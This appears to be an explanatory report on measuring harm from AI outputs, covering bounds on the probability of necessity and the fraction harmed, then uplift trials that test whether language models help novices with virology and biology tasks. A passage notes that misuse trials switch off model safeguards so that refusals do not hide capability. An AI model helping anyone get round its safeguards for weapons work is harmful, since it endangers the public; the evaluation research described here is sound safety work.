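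The calculation becomes much harder when an investigator adds records of which treatments people chose for themselves. The older method solves an optimisation problem with nⁿ × n unknowns for n treatments and n grades of outcome, which is 100 billion when n is 10. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that one set of formulas gives the sharp bounds for every n. Developers can therefore calculate the bounds even for finely graded outcomes, although they may still be too wide to be useful.

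### From the fraction harmed to the probability of necessity

In a randomised trial, the people whom the output would harm make up the same share of the output group as of the whole population, apart from sampling error. None of them is fine, because they all received the output. The PN is therefore the fraction harmed divided by the share who are not fine after the output, or h/(1 − p₁). Dividing the bounds on h in the same way gives

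max(0, p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)/(1 − p₁)

Tian and Pearl credit these bounds to a 1989 paper by Robins and Greenland. In the 50% and 60% example, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the trial doesn't narrow the probability that an injured user would have been fine without the assistant.

The trial is more informative when the output makes things worse on average. Suppose a bad outcome happens to 2% of users after a refusal and 3% after the output, or 200 and 300 cases per 10,000 users. The output must cause at least 100 cases, but it could cause more if it also prevents others.

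| Cases the output prevents | Cases it causes | Cases that happen either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 2/3 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 1 |

The first row assumes monotonicity, which here means that the output never prevents the bad outcome for anyone. The 200 people who would have had that outcome after a refusal therefore also have it after the output. The output caused the other 100 of the 300 cases, so the PN is exactly one third. Without monotonicity, the PN could be anywhere from one third to 1.

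Epidemiologists usually write the one-third figure in terms of the relative risk, RR, which is the risk with the output divided by the risk without it:

PN = (0.03 − 0.02)/0.03 = 1 − 1/RR

The relative risk is 1.5, so the excess risk ratio is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. Textbooks often call this ratio the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to that label because the ratio compares two frequencies and measures attribution only if the groups are comparable and monotonicity holds. Randomisation ensures comparability, but they think users of the formula rarely state the monotonicity assumption. If the groups are comparable but monotonicity fails, the formula still gives a valid lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN). A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a PN above one half, and courts have often used 2 as a threshold.

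The last row of the table is hard to believe, since the output would have to save everyone who would otherwise have been injured while injuring 300 other people. But the middle row describes an ordinary situation. Advice to stop a medicine could spare some users a side effect and cause a relapse in others, and if both outcomes count as "not fine", monotonicity fails. It may not hold in the radiation example either. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland argued exposure might conceivably have benefited some people, since doctors use radiation to treat cancer. Without monotonicity, the 37.5% for the Utah children becomes a range from 37.5% to 100%.

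Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, apply the formulas to online discussions among simulated users. In their hypothetical example, 30% of threads escalate into severe harassment, but only 8% do when a bot replies to the first uncivil message. Treating the bot's absence as the cause, they calculate a PN of 73% and a PS of 24%. Most threads that escalated without the bot would therefore have stayed civil with it, but most that stayed civil with it would have done so anyway. The researchers note that a bot that seems patronising might provoke some people, which would make both figures only lower bounds. Tian and Pearl's upper bounds then give ranges of 73% to 100% for the PN and 24% to 33% for the PS.

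Even when monotonicity holds, timing can make the excess risk ratio lower than the share of cases to which the exposure contributed. Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from the larger group of etiologic cases, in which the exposure contributed to the disease. Suppose that 50 of the 200 users who would have fallen ill within the month anyway fell ill a week earlier because of the output. These 50 are etiologic cases but not excess cases, so the output contributed to 150 of the 300 illnesses, or half, but the formula still gives one third. Pearl's PN also leaves out these 50 people, because it considers only whether the outcome occurs within the period.

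The bounds also apply only to people who received the output as if at random. Outside a trial, users choose what to ask. Those who seek out an answer might be mostly people who would have fallen ill whatever they read, or mostly people whom the answer would harm. Tian and Pearl show that if nothing is known about how people choose, a trial alone puts no limits on the PN among them. Combining the trial with records of what people choose and how they fare can narrow the range again, but only if people's choices are related to how they would respond. Shu and Li explain that when treatment is assigned at random, knowing who received what adds nothing to the trial's outcome rates.

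### When outcomes are partly chance

The PN is an average over people who received the output and are not fine. Adding details such as age or medical history narrows the average to fewer, more similar people. Tian and Pearl remark that if every relevant detail were included, the PN would be either 0 or 1.

This is only true if a complete description of a person determines what would have happened to her. Pearl assumes this in his models, and treats chance as ignorance of prior conditions. The assumption may not hold for users who act on advice. Tian and Pearl think it is reasonable to treat a patient's genes and physical traits as roughly constant, but less reasonable to treat economic behaviour that way, because changing outside forces keep acting on people. Whether a user follows an assistant's suggestion could easily depend on who happens to phone her that afternoon.

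*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) allows for outcomes that remain uncertain even when all their causes are known. In its models, a fully described person has a probability of being fine under each option, and the outcomes under the two options are independent draws.

In the earlier example of 100 identical users, each has a 50% chance of being fine after a refusal and a 60% chance after the output. The probability of being fine after the refusal but not after the output is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The other probabilities are 30% for fine either way, 30% for helped (fine only after the output) and 20% for not fine either way. These match the numbers for output B, so a population of identical users whose results depend on luck produces the same figures as a population of four fixed types.

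Watson and Beckers prove that for every model with chance outcomes, there is a model with fixed types that gives the same joint probabilities, and vice versa. The assumption-free bounds depend only on those joint probabilities, so they are the same for both.

The 20% means something different in each case. With fixed types, 20 particular users are worse off because of output B, even if nobody can tell which. With identical users and chance outcomes, the output improves everyone's prospects, and the 20% is the probability that a user's random outcome is bad after the output but would have been good after a refusal. An output with no effect would score higher on this measure. If the chance of being fine is 50% either way, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Watson and Beckers accept that the probability of harm in this sense is above zero for almost everyone, and suggest that decision-makers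 could compare it with the level an ineffective treatment would produce.

The PN changes in a similar way. If every user in the earlier example has the same risk of the bad outcome, 2% after a refusal and 3% with the output, then an injured user's PN is 98% by Watson and Beckers' definition, because a fresh draw after a refusal would have had a 98% chance of going well. It would also be 98% if the output had left the risk at 2%. Robins and Greenland's definition for chance outcomes divides the increase in a person's risk by her risk with the output. This gives one third for the harmful output and 0 for the one without effect. Their measure seems closer to what an injured user wants to know, since it depends on what the output did. But it only describes how much of her risk came from the output. It doesn't show whether she would have been fine after a refusal, and there may be no fact about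 that if the outcome really was a matter of chance.

The disagreement is over whether "would have" keeps a person's luck the same or draws it again. Pearl considers a version of the coin bet in which the coin is tossed after the bet. Some critics replied that a different bet might have changed the toss, for instance if saying "tails" disturbs the coin. Pearl then moves the coin to a distant room and has it tossed a split second after the bet, too soon for the bet to affect it even at the speed of light. It seems compelling that a winner who had bet the other way would have lost, even though the coin had not yet landed when the bet was made. This reasoning keeps the toss as it was, so the PN is 1. If the toss is treated as pure chance and drawn again, the PN is one half. Experiments with bets would not settle which is right.

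Monotonicity also helps much less when outcomes depend on chance. A natural version of it for such outcomes is that the output never lowers anyone's risk of the bad outcome. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland found this too weak to narrow the bounds on the PN at all. Watson and Beckers' assumption of independent draws narrows them a little. In the example with risks of 2% and 3%, their formula gives a range from one third to about 98.7%, while the upper bound without any assumption is 100%.

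With simulated users, researchers can run the same conversation with and without an intervention, as Goyal and colleagues propose. But a language model playing the users normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if the intervention does nothing. Repeating each conversation many times would reveal its risk under each condition, which is enough to calculate Robins and Greenland's measure. To find out how one particular run would have gone under the other condition, researchers would have to reuse the same random numbers, and the answer could then depend on how the software turns those numbers into words.

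## Which extra data or assumptions narrow the range?

In a trial where 50% of users are fine after a refusal and 60% are fine after the output, the output could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 40% of users. Researchers can narrow this range by collecting more data or by making an assumption about how a person's outcome after a refusal is related to their outcome after the output.

### Recorded traits

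Suppose the trial also recorded whether each user was new to the medicine. Half were, and the output was very good for long-term patients but bad for new ones.

| Group | Fine after a refusal | Fine after the output | Lowest fraction harmed | Highest fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term patients | 20% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| New patients | 80% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 50% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
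| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 50% | 60% | 25% | 40% |

The same trial now proves that the output harms at least a quarter of users. Kallus shows that the sharp bounds come from working out the bounds for each group and then averaging them, weighted by group size. If p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the shares of people with traits x who are fine without and with the output, then

average of max(0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)) ≤ h ≤ average of min(p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x))

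The lower bound rises because the gains of long-term patients no longer offset the losses of new ones. This happens only if the output is worse on average for some groups and better for others. The upper bound stays at 40% because the share who are not fine after the output (1 − p₁) sets the limit in both groups. It would fall if p₀ set the limit in one group and 1 − p₁ in the other.

Kallus applied the method to a French trial of job counselling. He considered a hypothetical switch from private to public counselling, which would slightly raise the share of people who found work within six months. Without using any traits, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero. Using the traits recorded before the trial, it was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public. But the traits predicted employment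 only weakly, so the lower bound was at most a few percentage points and the upper bound stayed above 20%.

The average loss across any set of groups is a valid lower bound on the fraction harmed, so if a model is wrong about which groups lose out, the bound is still valid but lower than it could be. Researchers have to choose the groups using one part of the data and measure the losses in another, or they may mistake noise for harm.

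Using more traits also leaves fewer users in each group, which makes the estimates noisier. Traits rarely remove the uncertainty completely, because one of the two outcomes would have to be certain in practically every group.

### Graded outcomes

Suppose users rate their wellbeing a month later from 0 to 100, instead of reporting only "fine" or "not fine". The scores give more information and can reveal harm even when users' traits aren't recorded.

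| Score | After a refusal | After the output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or below | 15% | 30% |
| Above 40, up to 70 | 65% | 25% |
| Above 70 | 20% | 45% |

If the average scores in the three bands are 30, 55 and 85, the overall average is about 57 after a refusal and 61 after the output. But the share of users scoring 40 or below doubles from 15% to 30%, so the output harms at least 15% of users, who would have scored above 40 after a refusal. The share scoring above 70 rises by 25 points, so at least 25% of users are better off and at most 75% can be worse off.

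The Makarov bounds, named after the mathematician G. D. Makarov, apply this reasoning at every possible cut-off and keep the largest gaps. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of people who score t or less without and with the output. Then

max(0, largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t)) ≤ h ≤ 1 − max(0, largest value of F₀(t) − F₁(t))

If the gaps at 40 and 70 are the largest, the range is 15% to 75%. Scores with only a few possible values need a small adjustment for ties. As with yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can calculate the bounds within groups and average them, which usually narrows the range.

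A range of 15% to 75% is still very wide, partly because the fraction harmed counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of fifty. Kallus gives a version of the bounds for the share of people who lose more than a chosen amount, which would often be more useful to a developer.

### Direct and indirect harm

Yan and colleagues use the Makarov bounds to divide harm into direct and indirect harm. In the earlier example, an assistant's bad advice also kept a user away from a forum with equally bad advice. Her direct harm is how much worse off the output would leave her if she still visited the forum as much as she would have after a refusal. Her indirect harm is how much worse off she is because the output changed her forum visits.

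The fractions of people harmed directly and indirectly do not add up to the total fraction harmed. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a treatment harms half the population directly but helps them indirectly by the same amount, and does the reverse for the other half. The direct and indirect fractions are both 50%, but the total is zero because everyone ends up as they would have without the treatment.

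Yan and colleagues apply the method to Moving to Opportunity, a randomised trial that offered American families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier research found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer worsened psychological distress for between 34% and 48% of adults. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty is 4% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use, while the range for harm through all other routes is 32% to 46%. Allowing for sampling error, they conclude that these other routes harmed at least 27% of participants.

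That figure is surprisingly high for a programme that helped on average, and there are reasons for caution. Any worsening in the distress score counts as harm, however small. A simpler way of estimating the same bounds gives 13% to 64% for total harm, although it was generally less accurate in the researchers' simulations. Separating the routes also requires assuming that no unrecorded trait affected both where people lived and how they felt, because the trial randomised the vouchers but not the neighbourhoods. An analysis of forum visits would need a similar assumption, because worried users may be more likely both to visit a forum and to fall ill.

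### What people choose for themselves

People who choose a treatment differ from those who avoid it, and these differences can be informative when combined with data from a trial. They are also why researchers usually distrust data on people who chose their own treatment.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose a survey of patients who were free to choose finds that all of them survived. If the drug did nothing, 10% would have died whatever they chose. The drug must therefore save 10% and kill another 10%, and the patients in both groups must somehow have avoided the option that would have killed them.

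The same reasoning works with less extreme numbers. Suppose that, outside the trial, half of users seek the output and half avoid it. The share who are fine is 80% among seekers and 70% among avoiders, or 75% overall. The trial shows that only 60% would be fine if everyone received the output. Giving it to everyone changes nothing for the seekers, who already have it. At least 15% of all users must therefore be avoiders who are fine now but would not be fine with the output.

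Tian and Pearl derived the general bounds. Let p be the share of people who are fine when they choose for themselves, and let s be the share who either chose the output and are not fine or avoided it and are fine. Then

max(0, p₀ − p₁, p − p₁, p₀ − p) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁, s, p₀ − p₁ + 1 − s)

Here s is 45%, and the range for the fraction harmed is 15% to 40%.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a person's own choice works like any other recorded trait. Avoiders who are fine make up 35% of all users. The trial shows that 50% of all users would be fine after a refusal, so the other 15% must be seekers. This means 30% of seekers would be fine after a refusal. A similar subtraction shows that 40% of avoiders would be fine after the output.

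| Group | Fine after a refusal | Fine after the output | Range for the fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers | 30% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| Avoiders | 70% | 40% | 30% to 60% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 15% to 40% |

Averaging the two groups gives the same range as Tian and Pearl's formula. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the combined data show harm to individuals exactly when they show a worse average outcome for seekers or for avoiders. Before randomly assigning trial participants, a developer could therefore ask them what they would choose. Sarvet and Stensrud note that trials rarely record this.

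Sometimes the bounds meet, as they do in Mueller and Pearl's drug example. In a trial, the drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both sexes. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not, while among women, 27% survive if they take it and 70% if they don't. Together, these figures imply that the drug harms exactly 21% of men and no women. But the men's figures can hold only if every man who avoided the drug would have died with it and every man who took it would have died without it. Sarvet and Stensrud show that, as with a trial alone, exact answers generally depend on this kind of certainty.

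Choices can also change the probability of necessity (PN). In a hypothetical lawsuit described by Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 trial patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. The trial alone suggests that the drug caused at least one-eighth of the deaths among patients who took it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Deaths among avoiders therefore amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which equals the trial's death rate without the drug. This means nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so the drug caused every death among them and the PN is 100%.

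These calculations assume consistency, meaning here that a person would have the same outcome whether they chose the output or a trial assigned it to them. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. The assumption seems at least as doubtful for advice. Someone who sought permission to stop a medicine is probably more likely to act on an answer than someone who received it in an experiment. The trial and the survey must also represent the same population, and a developer would need to know how people who never asked the assistant fared.

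Several trials can sometimes replace data on choices. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) uses differences between studies to calculate the fraction harmed. Suppose 50% of users in one city are fine after a refusal and 60% after the output, while the figures in a second city are 70% and 64%. Assume that among people who would have been fine after a refusal, the output leaves the same share fine in both cities, and that the same holds among everyone else. The figures then fit both cities only if 70% of the people who would have been fine stay fine and 50% of the others become fine. The output therefore harms 30% of the first city's 50%, or 15% of its users. This answer is exact, but only if the assumption about the cities holds. The assumption could fail if, for instance, people in the second city are also more likely to check the advice with a doctor. Shahn and Madigan (2025) point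 out in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* that one study is sometimes enough for this approach.

### Monotonicity

The simplest way to remove the uncertainty is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the output never harms anyone. The fraction harmed is then zero, and the 10-point average gain is also the fraction helped. This doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the output harms anyone, because it assumes that the output doesn't.

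People often assume that a treatment harms nobody without noticing that they are doing so. Doctors summarise trials by the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must receive a treatment to prevent one bad outcome. They usually calculate it as one divided by the average effect, which would be 10 for the output here. Mueller and Pearl point out that this calculation is correct only if the no-harm assumption holds. Without it, the output could help between 10% and 50% of users, so the number needed to treat could be from 2 to 10.

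Data can refute monotonicity but can seldom confirm it. If monotonicity holds, meaning the output never harms anyone, the share who are fine when people choose for themselves must lie between the two trial results. In the example with seekers and avoiders, that share is 75%, outside the range of 50% to 60%, so the output must harm someone. Tian and Pearl note that a failed test could also mean that the trial and the survey covered different populations. Passing the test proves little, because populations in which the output harms some people can pass too. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) makes a similar point about trial results alone, which typically can't settle whether monotonicity holds.

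Monotonicity is especially doubtful for advice, because the assistant doesn't know each person's circumstances, and a general answer is likely to suit some people and mislead others. It is more plausible for a narrow outcome that an output can change in only one direction, such as the loss of files in the earlier example.

### Weaker assumptions

Researchers can also make a less extreme assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) limits the correlation between them. If the correlation is positive, the same people tend to be fine after a refusal and after the output, whereas at zero one outcome doesn't help predict the other. Positive correlation is often plausible, since healthier users are likely to do better whatever the assistant returns. In the 50% and 60% trial, a correlation between 0 and 0.5 would put the fraction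 harmed between about 8% and 20%, so the output would have to harm some people even though it helps on average. No trial can measure this correlation, so the limits have to come from other knowledge.

Watson and Beckers propose three assumptions for their models with chance outcomes.

The first is stochastic monotonicity, which means that the output never lowers anyone's probability of being fine, though individual outcomes can still go badly by chance. Under this assumption, the fraction harmed cannot exceed (1 − average effect)/4, which is 22.5% in the example. The 4 comes from people whose chance of being fine is 50% either way, because their probability of harm, calculated earlier as one quarter, is the highest the assumption allows. In Watson and Beckers' example of a treatment decision, the assumption lowers the highest possible fraction harmed from 16% to 11.5%. It is still doubtful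 for advice that misleads some users, since such advice may lower their probability of being fine.

The second is the margin condition, which requires every relevant probability to be at least a set distance from 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.1, every user has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being fine under either option. This rules out users who are certain to be fine or certain not to be.

| Assumption added to the 50% and 60% trial | Range for the fraction harmed |
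|---|---|
| None | 0% to 40% |
| Correlation between 0 and 0.5 | 8% to 20% |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 0% to 22% |
| Margin of 0.1 for both outcomes | 8% to 32% |
| Monotonicity (the output never harms) | 0% |

Watson and Beckers tested the margin condition on income data from 48,842 people, asking whether a university degree causes people to earn more than $50,000. They fitted a model in which age affects both education and income, then left age out of the analysis. Because they had built the model, they knew the correct margin was about 0.122. Using this margin reduced the width of the range from 0.344 to 0.069 for the probability of necessity (PN), and from 0.161 to 0.030 for the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

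Someone analysing real data would not know the correct margin. Watson and Beckers' test shows only whether some model with a given margin could fit the data. In the income example, margins up to about 0.159 passed, although the true margin was 0.122. Watson and Beckers warn that a wrong margin can produce bounds that don't contain the true value. They also call 0.122 optimistic, because real people differ in more than whether they are over or under 45, and describing them in more detail moves their probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

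Watson and Beckers' third assumption, soft exogeneity, is for studies in which treatment was almost random. It limits how far any person's chance of receiving the treatment can differ from the average. They tested it on a model based on JOBS II, a trial of a job-search programme in Michigan, and hid participants' earlier depression from the analysis. When they allowed a difference of about 1.25 percentage points, the ranges for all three probabilities of causation shrank by about 40%. The assumption could help a developer who releases a model to some users before others without fully randomising the order. It adds nothing in a fully randomised trial, because everyone's chance of treatment is already known.

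Since the correct settings are usually unknown, Watson and Beckers suggest choosing them conservatively or reporting the bounds for a range of settings. Readers can then see how strong an assumption a conclusion needs.

### Repeated trials on one person

If an effect is temporary, researchers can give the same person both options at different times. In a crossover trial, each participant receives both options in random order. An N-of-1 trial switches a single person between the options many times. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) calls N-of-1 trials the gold standard for finding which interventions work for a specific individual.

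Suppose an app flips a coin each evening for 40 evenings to decide whether an assistant gives a user bedtime advice. If she sleeps 6.8 hours on average without the advice and 6.2 hours with it, the advice probably makes her sleep worse. This is an average over her evenings, so it doesn't show how the advice affected her on any particular night, but it is much closer to what she wants to know than an average over strangers. If many users did the same, a developer could estimate how many of them the advice harms on average, after allowing for the noise in each person's result.

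The design works only if the problem recurs and the effect wears off. Researchers often leave a gap, called a washout, between the two options. A crossover trial of forest and urban bathing (*Short-term effects of urban versus forest bathing*) left a week between them and measured participants again before the second period. Most measures did not differ significantly from the first baseline, but with only 36 people enrolled, the trial could have missed modest lingering effects. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) instead models how an effect fades over a limited number of steps. The effect of Monday's advice can then last until Wednesday, for example, as long as it eventually disappears.

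Researchers have begun to use repeated designs with language models. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants received a motivational message each day from a system chosen at random from five, some of which used a language model. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compared five approaches in a similar way over 28 days. Each person would have received about five or six messages from each approach, which is probably too few to show which one suited them. Both studies tested short messages, which are easier to alternate than long conversations.

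A conversation is harder to repeat when it teaches the user something. *Impact of ChatGPT-assisted personalized learning on teaching acute abdomen* describes a 2024 crossover trial in which 100 medical students in Pakistan learned both with ChatGPT-4 and by conventional teaching, in different orders. A student who learns to recognise appendicitis in the first phase still knows how in the second. A washout period between phases cannot fix this, because the teaching is meant to produce lasting knowledge.

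Using new questions in the second period helps somewhat. In *Utility of a Smartphone-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Pressure Ulcer Management*, physicians chose treatments for five photographed ulcers, waited at least a week, and then judged five different ones. Half used the software first and half second, and both groups faced the same questions in each period. Physicians couldn't reuse remembered answers, but those who used the software first might still have learned general rules from it.

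Clearing an assistant's memory does not make a user forget that it frightened them about a symptom or persuaded them to leave a partner. Researchers also cannot ethically repeat an output that might cause a serious injury, and they cannot retest a user who has died. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* proposes using a language model to suggest what might help a patient and an N-of-1 trial to check the suggestion when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That could work for recurring problems such as poor sleep, but not for a single decision to stop a medicine whose withdrawal could be fatal.

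## What do uplift evaluations measure?

An uplift evaluation measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, usually through a randomised trial. When the task is dangerous, developers use the result to judge how much harm users could do to others with the system's help. The participants then stand in for potential attackers, and the potential victims take no part.

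### What "uplift" means

In a trial, uplift is an average effect, calculated as the success rate of people with the AI system minus the success rate of people without it. Some researchers instead report the first rate divided by the second.

Organisations also use "uplift" in other ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists four that conflict. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining how to measure it. In 2024, OpenAI used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which need not involve any people. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*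 uses it for what a model adds to the abilities of small organisations that carry out cyberattacks, or of people trying to develop weapons.

The word "uplift" also suggests an improvement, but a trial can find no effect or a negative one. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because people do not always perform better with AI.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) quote a definition of uplift that measures performance "relative to status quo tools", such as internet search. But in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept becomes clear only alongside a threat model, which describes an attacker's motives, skills and resources. For example, the right measure might be whether the attacker finishes a task at all if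 they are a lone amateur, or how much they make if they need a certain quantity of a product.

### How a trial works

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies. Six of the studies dealt with biology, and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. All but one were randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a language model. The median study had 110 participants.

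Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, randomly assign them to groups, and give everyone the same task. The control group usually has internet access with AI tools blocked, and the other group has internet access and one or more AI models. Ideally, graders who don't know who was in which group then score the results, and the researchers compare the group averages using an analysis they registered in advance.

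In misuse trials, researchers often switch off some of the models' safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The results then apply to an attacker who has bypassed those safeguards, and an ordinary user would get less help. A trial also measures the overall effect of having access to a model, which may involve hundreds of outputs, some useful and some misleading.

Such trials used to be rare among developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported one. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon.

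### The baseline in company frameworks

Developers have published frameworks that specify how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it.

These thresholds need a baseline, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the "baseline of tools available in 2021". A model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to those tools would give them, and that help enables them to create known threats. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

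Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the policy gives no baseline year for this threshold. A model meets the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it in place of scarce experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

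A company that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year prevents this. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each of five new models raises the share by 3 percentage points. The fifth model adds only 3 points to the fourth, but 15 points to the 2021 baseline. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared this gradual increase to the story of the boiling frog.

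A fixed baseline is less useful for estimating what one more release would change. If rival models already offer the same help, withholding a new model may protect nobody. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report. The company also commits to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even when its own models add little to it.

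Trials cannot reproduce the 2021 baseline exactly. Researchers can block chatbots, but their control group still searches an internet with several years of newer material, some of it written by AI. If that material helps the control group, the trial will understate the uplift over 2021 tools.

### The Active Site trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that it was unclear whether a novice could turn this knowledge into laboratory work. He and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site ran a trial to test this.

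*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers gave all of them four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

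The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The models produced no detectable uplift, but with only nine successes the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut completion by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

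Success was more common in the cell culture task, at 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because the models could have affected who kept attending.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with the models tended to get further through each task, and they finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

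Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests to check only whether the models raised success rates. This is reasonable for a study of misuse, but such a test cannot provide significant evidence that the models made people worse at a task.

### How many people did the models enable?

The bounds for the fraction harmed, and the matching bounds for the fraction helped, also apply to these results. A participant is "helped" if they would succeed with the models and fail without them.

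| | Cell culture task | Core sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the internet alone | 55.3% | 6.6% |
| Success with models and the internet | 68.8% | 5.2% |
| Average effect | +13.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Would succeed only with the models | 13.5% to 44.7% | 0% to 5.2% |
| Would succeed only without the models | 0% to 31.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |

In the cell culture task, the models could have enabled as few as 13.5% of participants to succeed and made nobody fail, or enabled 44.7% to succeed and made 31.2% fail. Between 20% and 65% of the people who succeeded with the models would have failed without them.

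These ranges treat the observed rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error, the average effect in the cell culture task could be anywhere from about −2 to +29 points, so the true minimum could be below 13.5%. The 1.4% in the core sequence comes from a difference of one person, so it isn't evidence that the models made anyone fail.

The upper figure for the core sequence matters more. All four people who completed the sequence with the models might have been unable to do so without them, even though the average effect was slightly negative. A result of "no uplift on average" is therefore compatible with the models enabling up to 5.2% of participants to complete the sequence, before accounting for sampling error.

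It seems unlikely that the models made anything close to 31% of people fail the cell culture task, because participants with the models could also use the internet, ignore bad advice and start again. If the models made nobody fail, the observed rates imply that they enabled exactly 13.5% of people to succeed. But it is plausible that they made some people fail, because time was limited and the models frequently recommended the wrong materials in another task.

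Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect in the cell culture task varied with participants' reasoning ability or their earlier experience of biology or language models, and found no significant differences. However, a trial of this size could easily miss such differences. Even if the average effect was the same in every group, access to a model could have helped some people in a group and hindered others.

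### Computer-based tasks and newer models

A second trial from February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets, and novices with language models beat them on three of those.

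*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This fits the design of the tasks. A model can often answer a written question by itself, so a novice only has to pass the answer on, but a novice can't do laboratory work just by copying a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants were making the answers worse.

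Zhang and colleagues used two designs. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between tasks with the models and tasks without them, while 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds mostly did one task each under one condition. Like a crossover trial, the alternating design keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison. But nobody answered the same question from scratch under both conditions, so the design can measure each person's average performance with and without the models but can't identify which answers the models changed.

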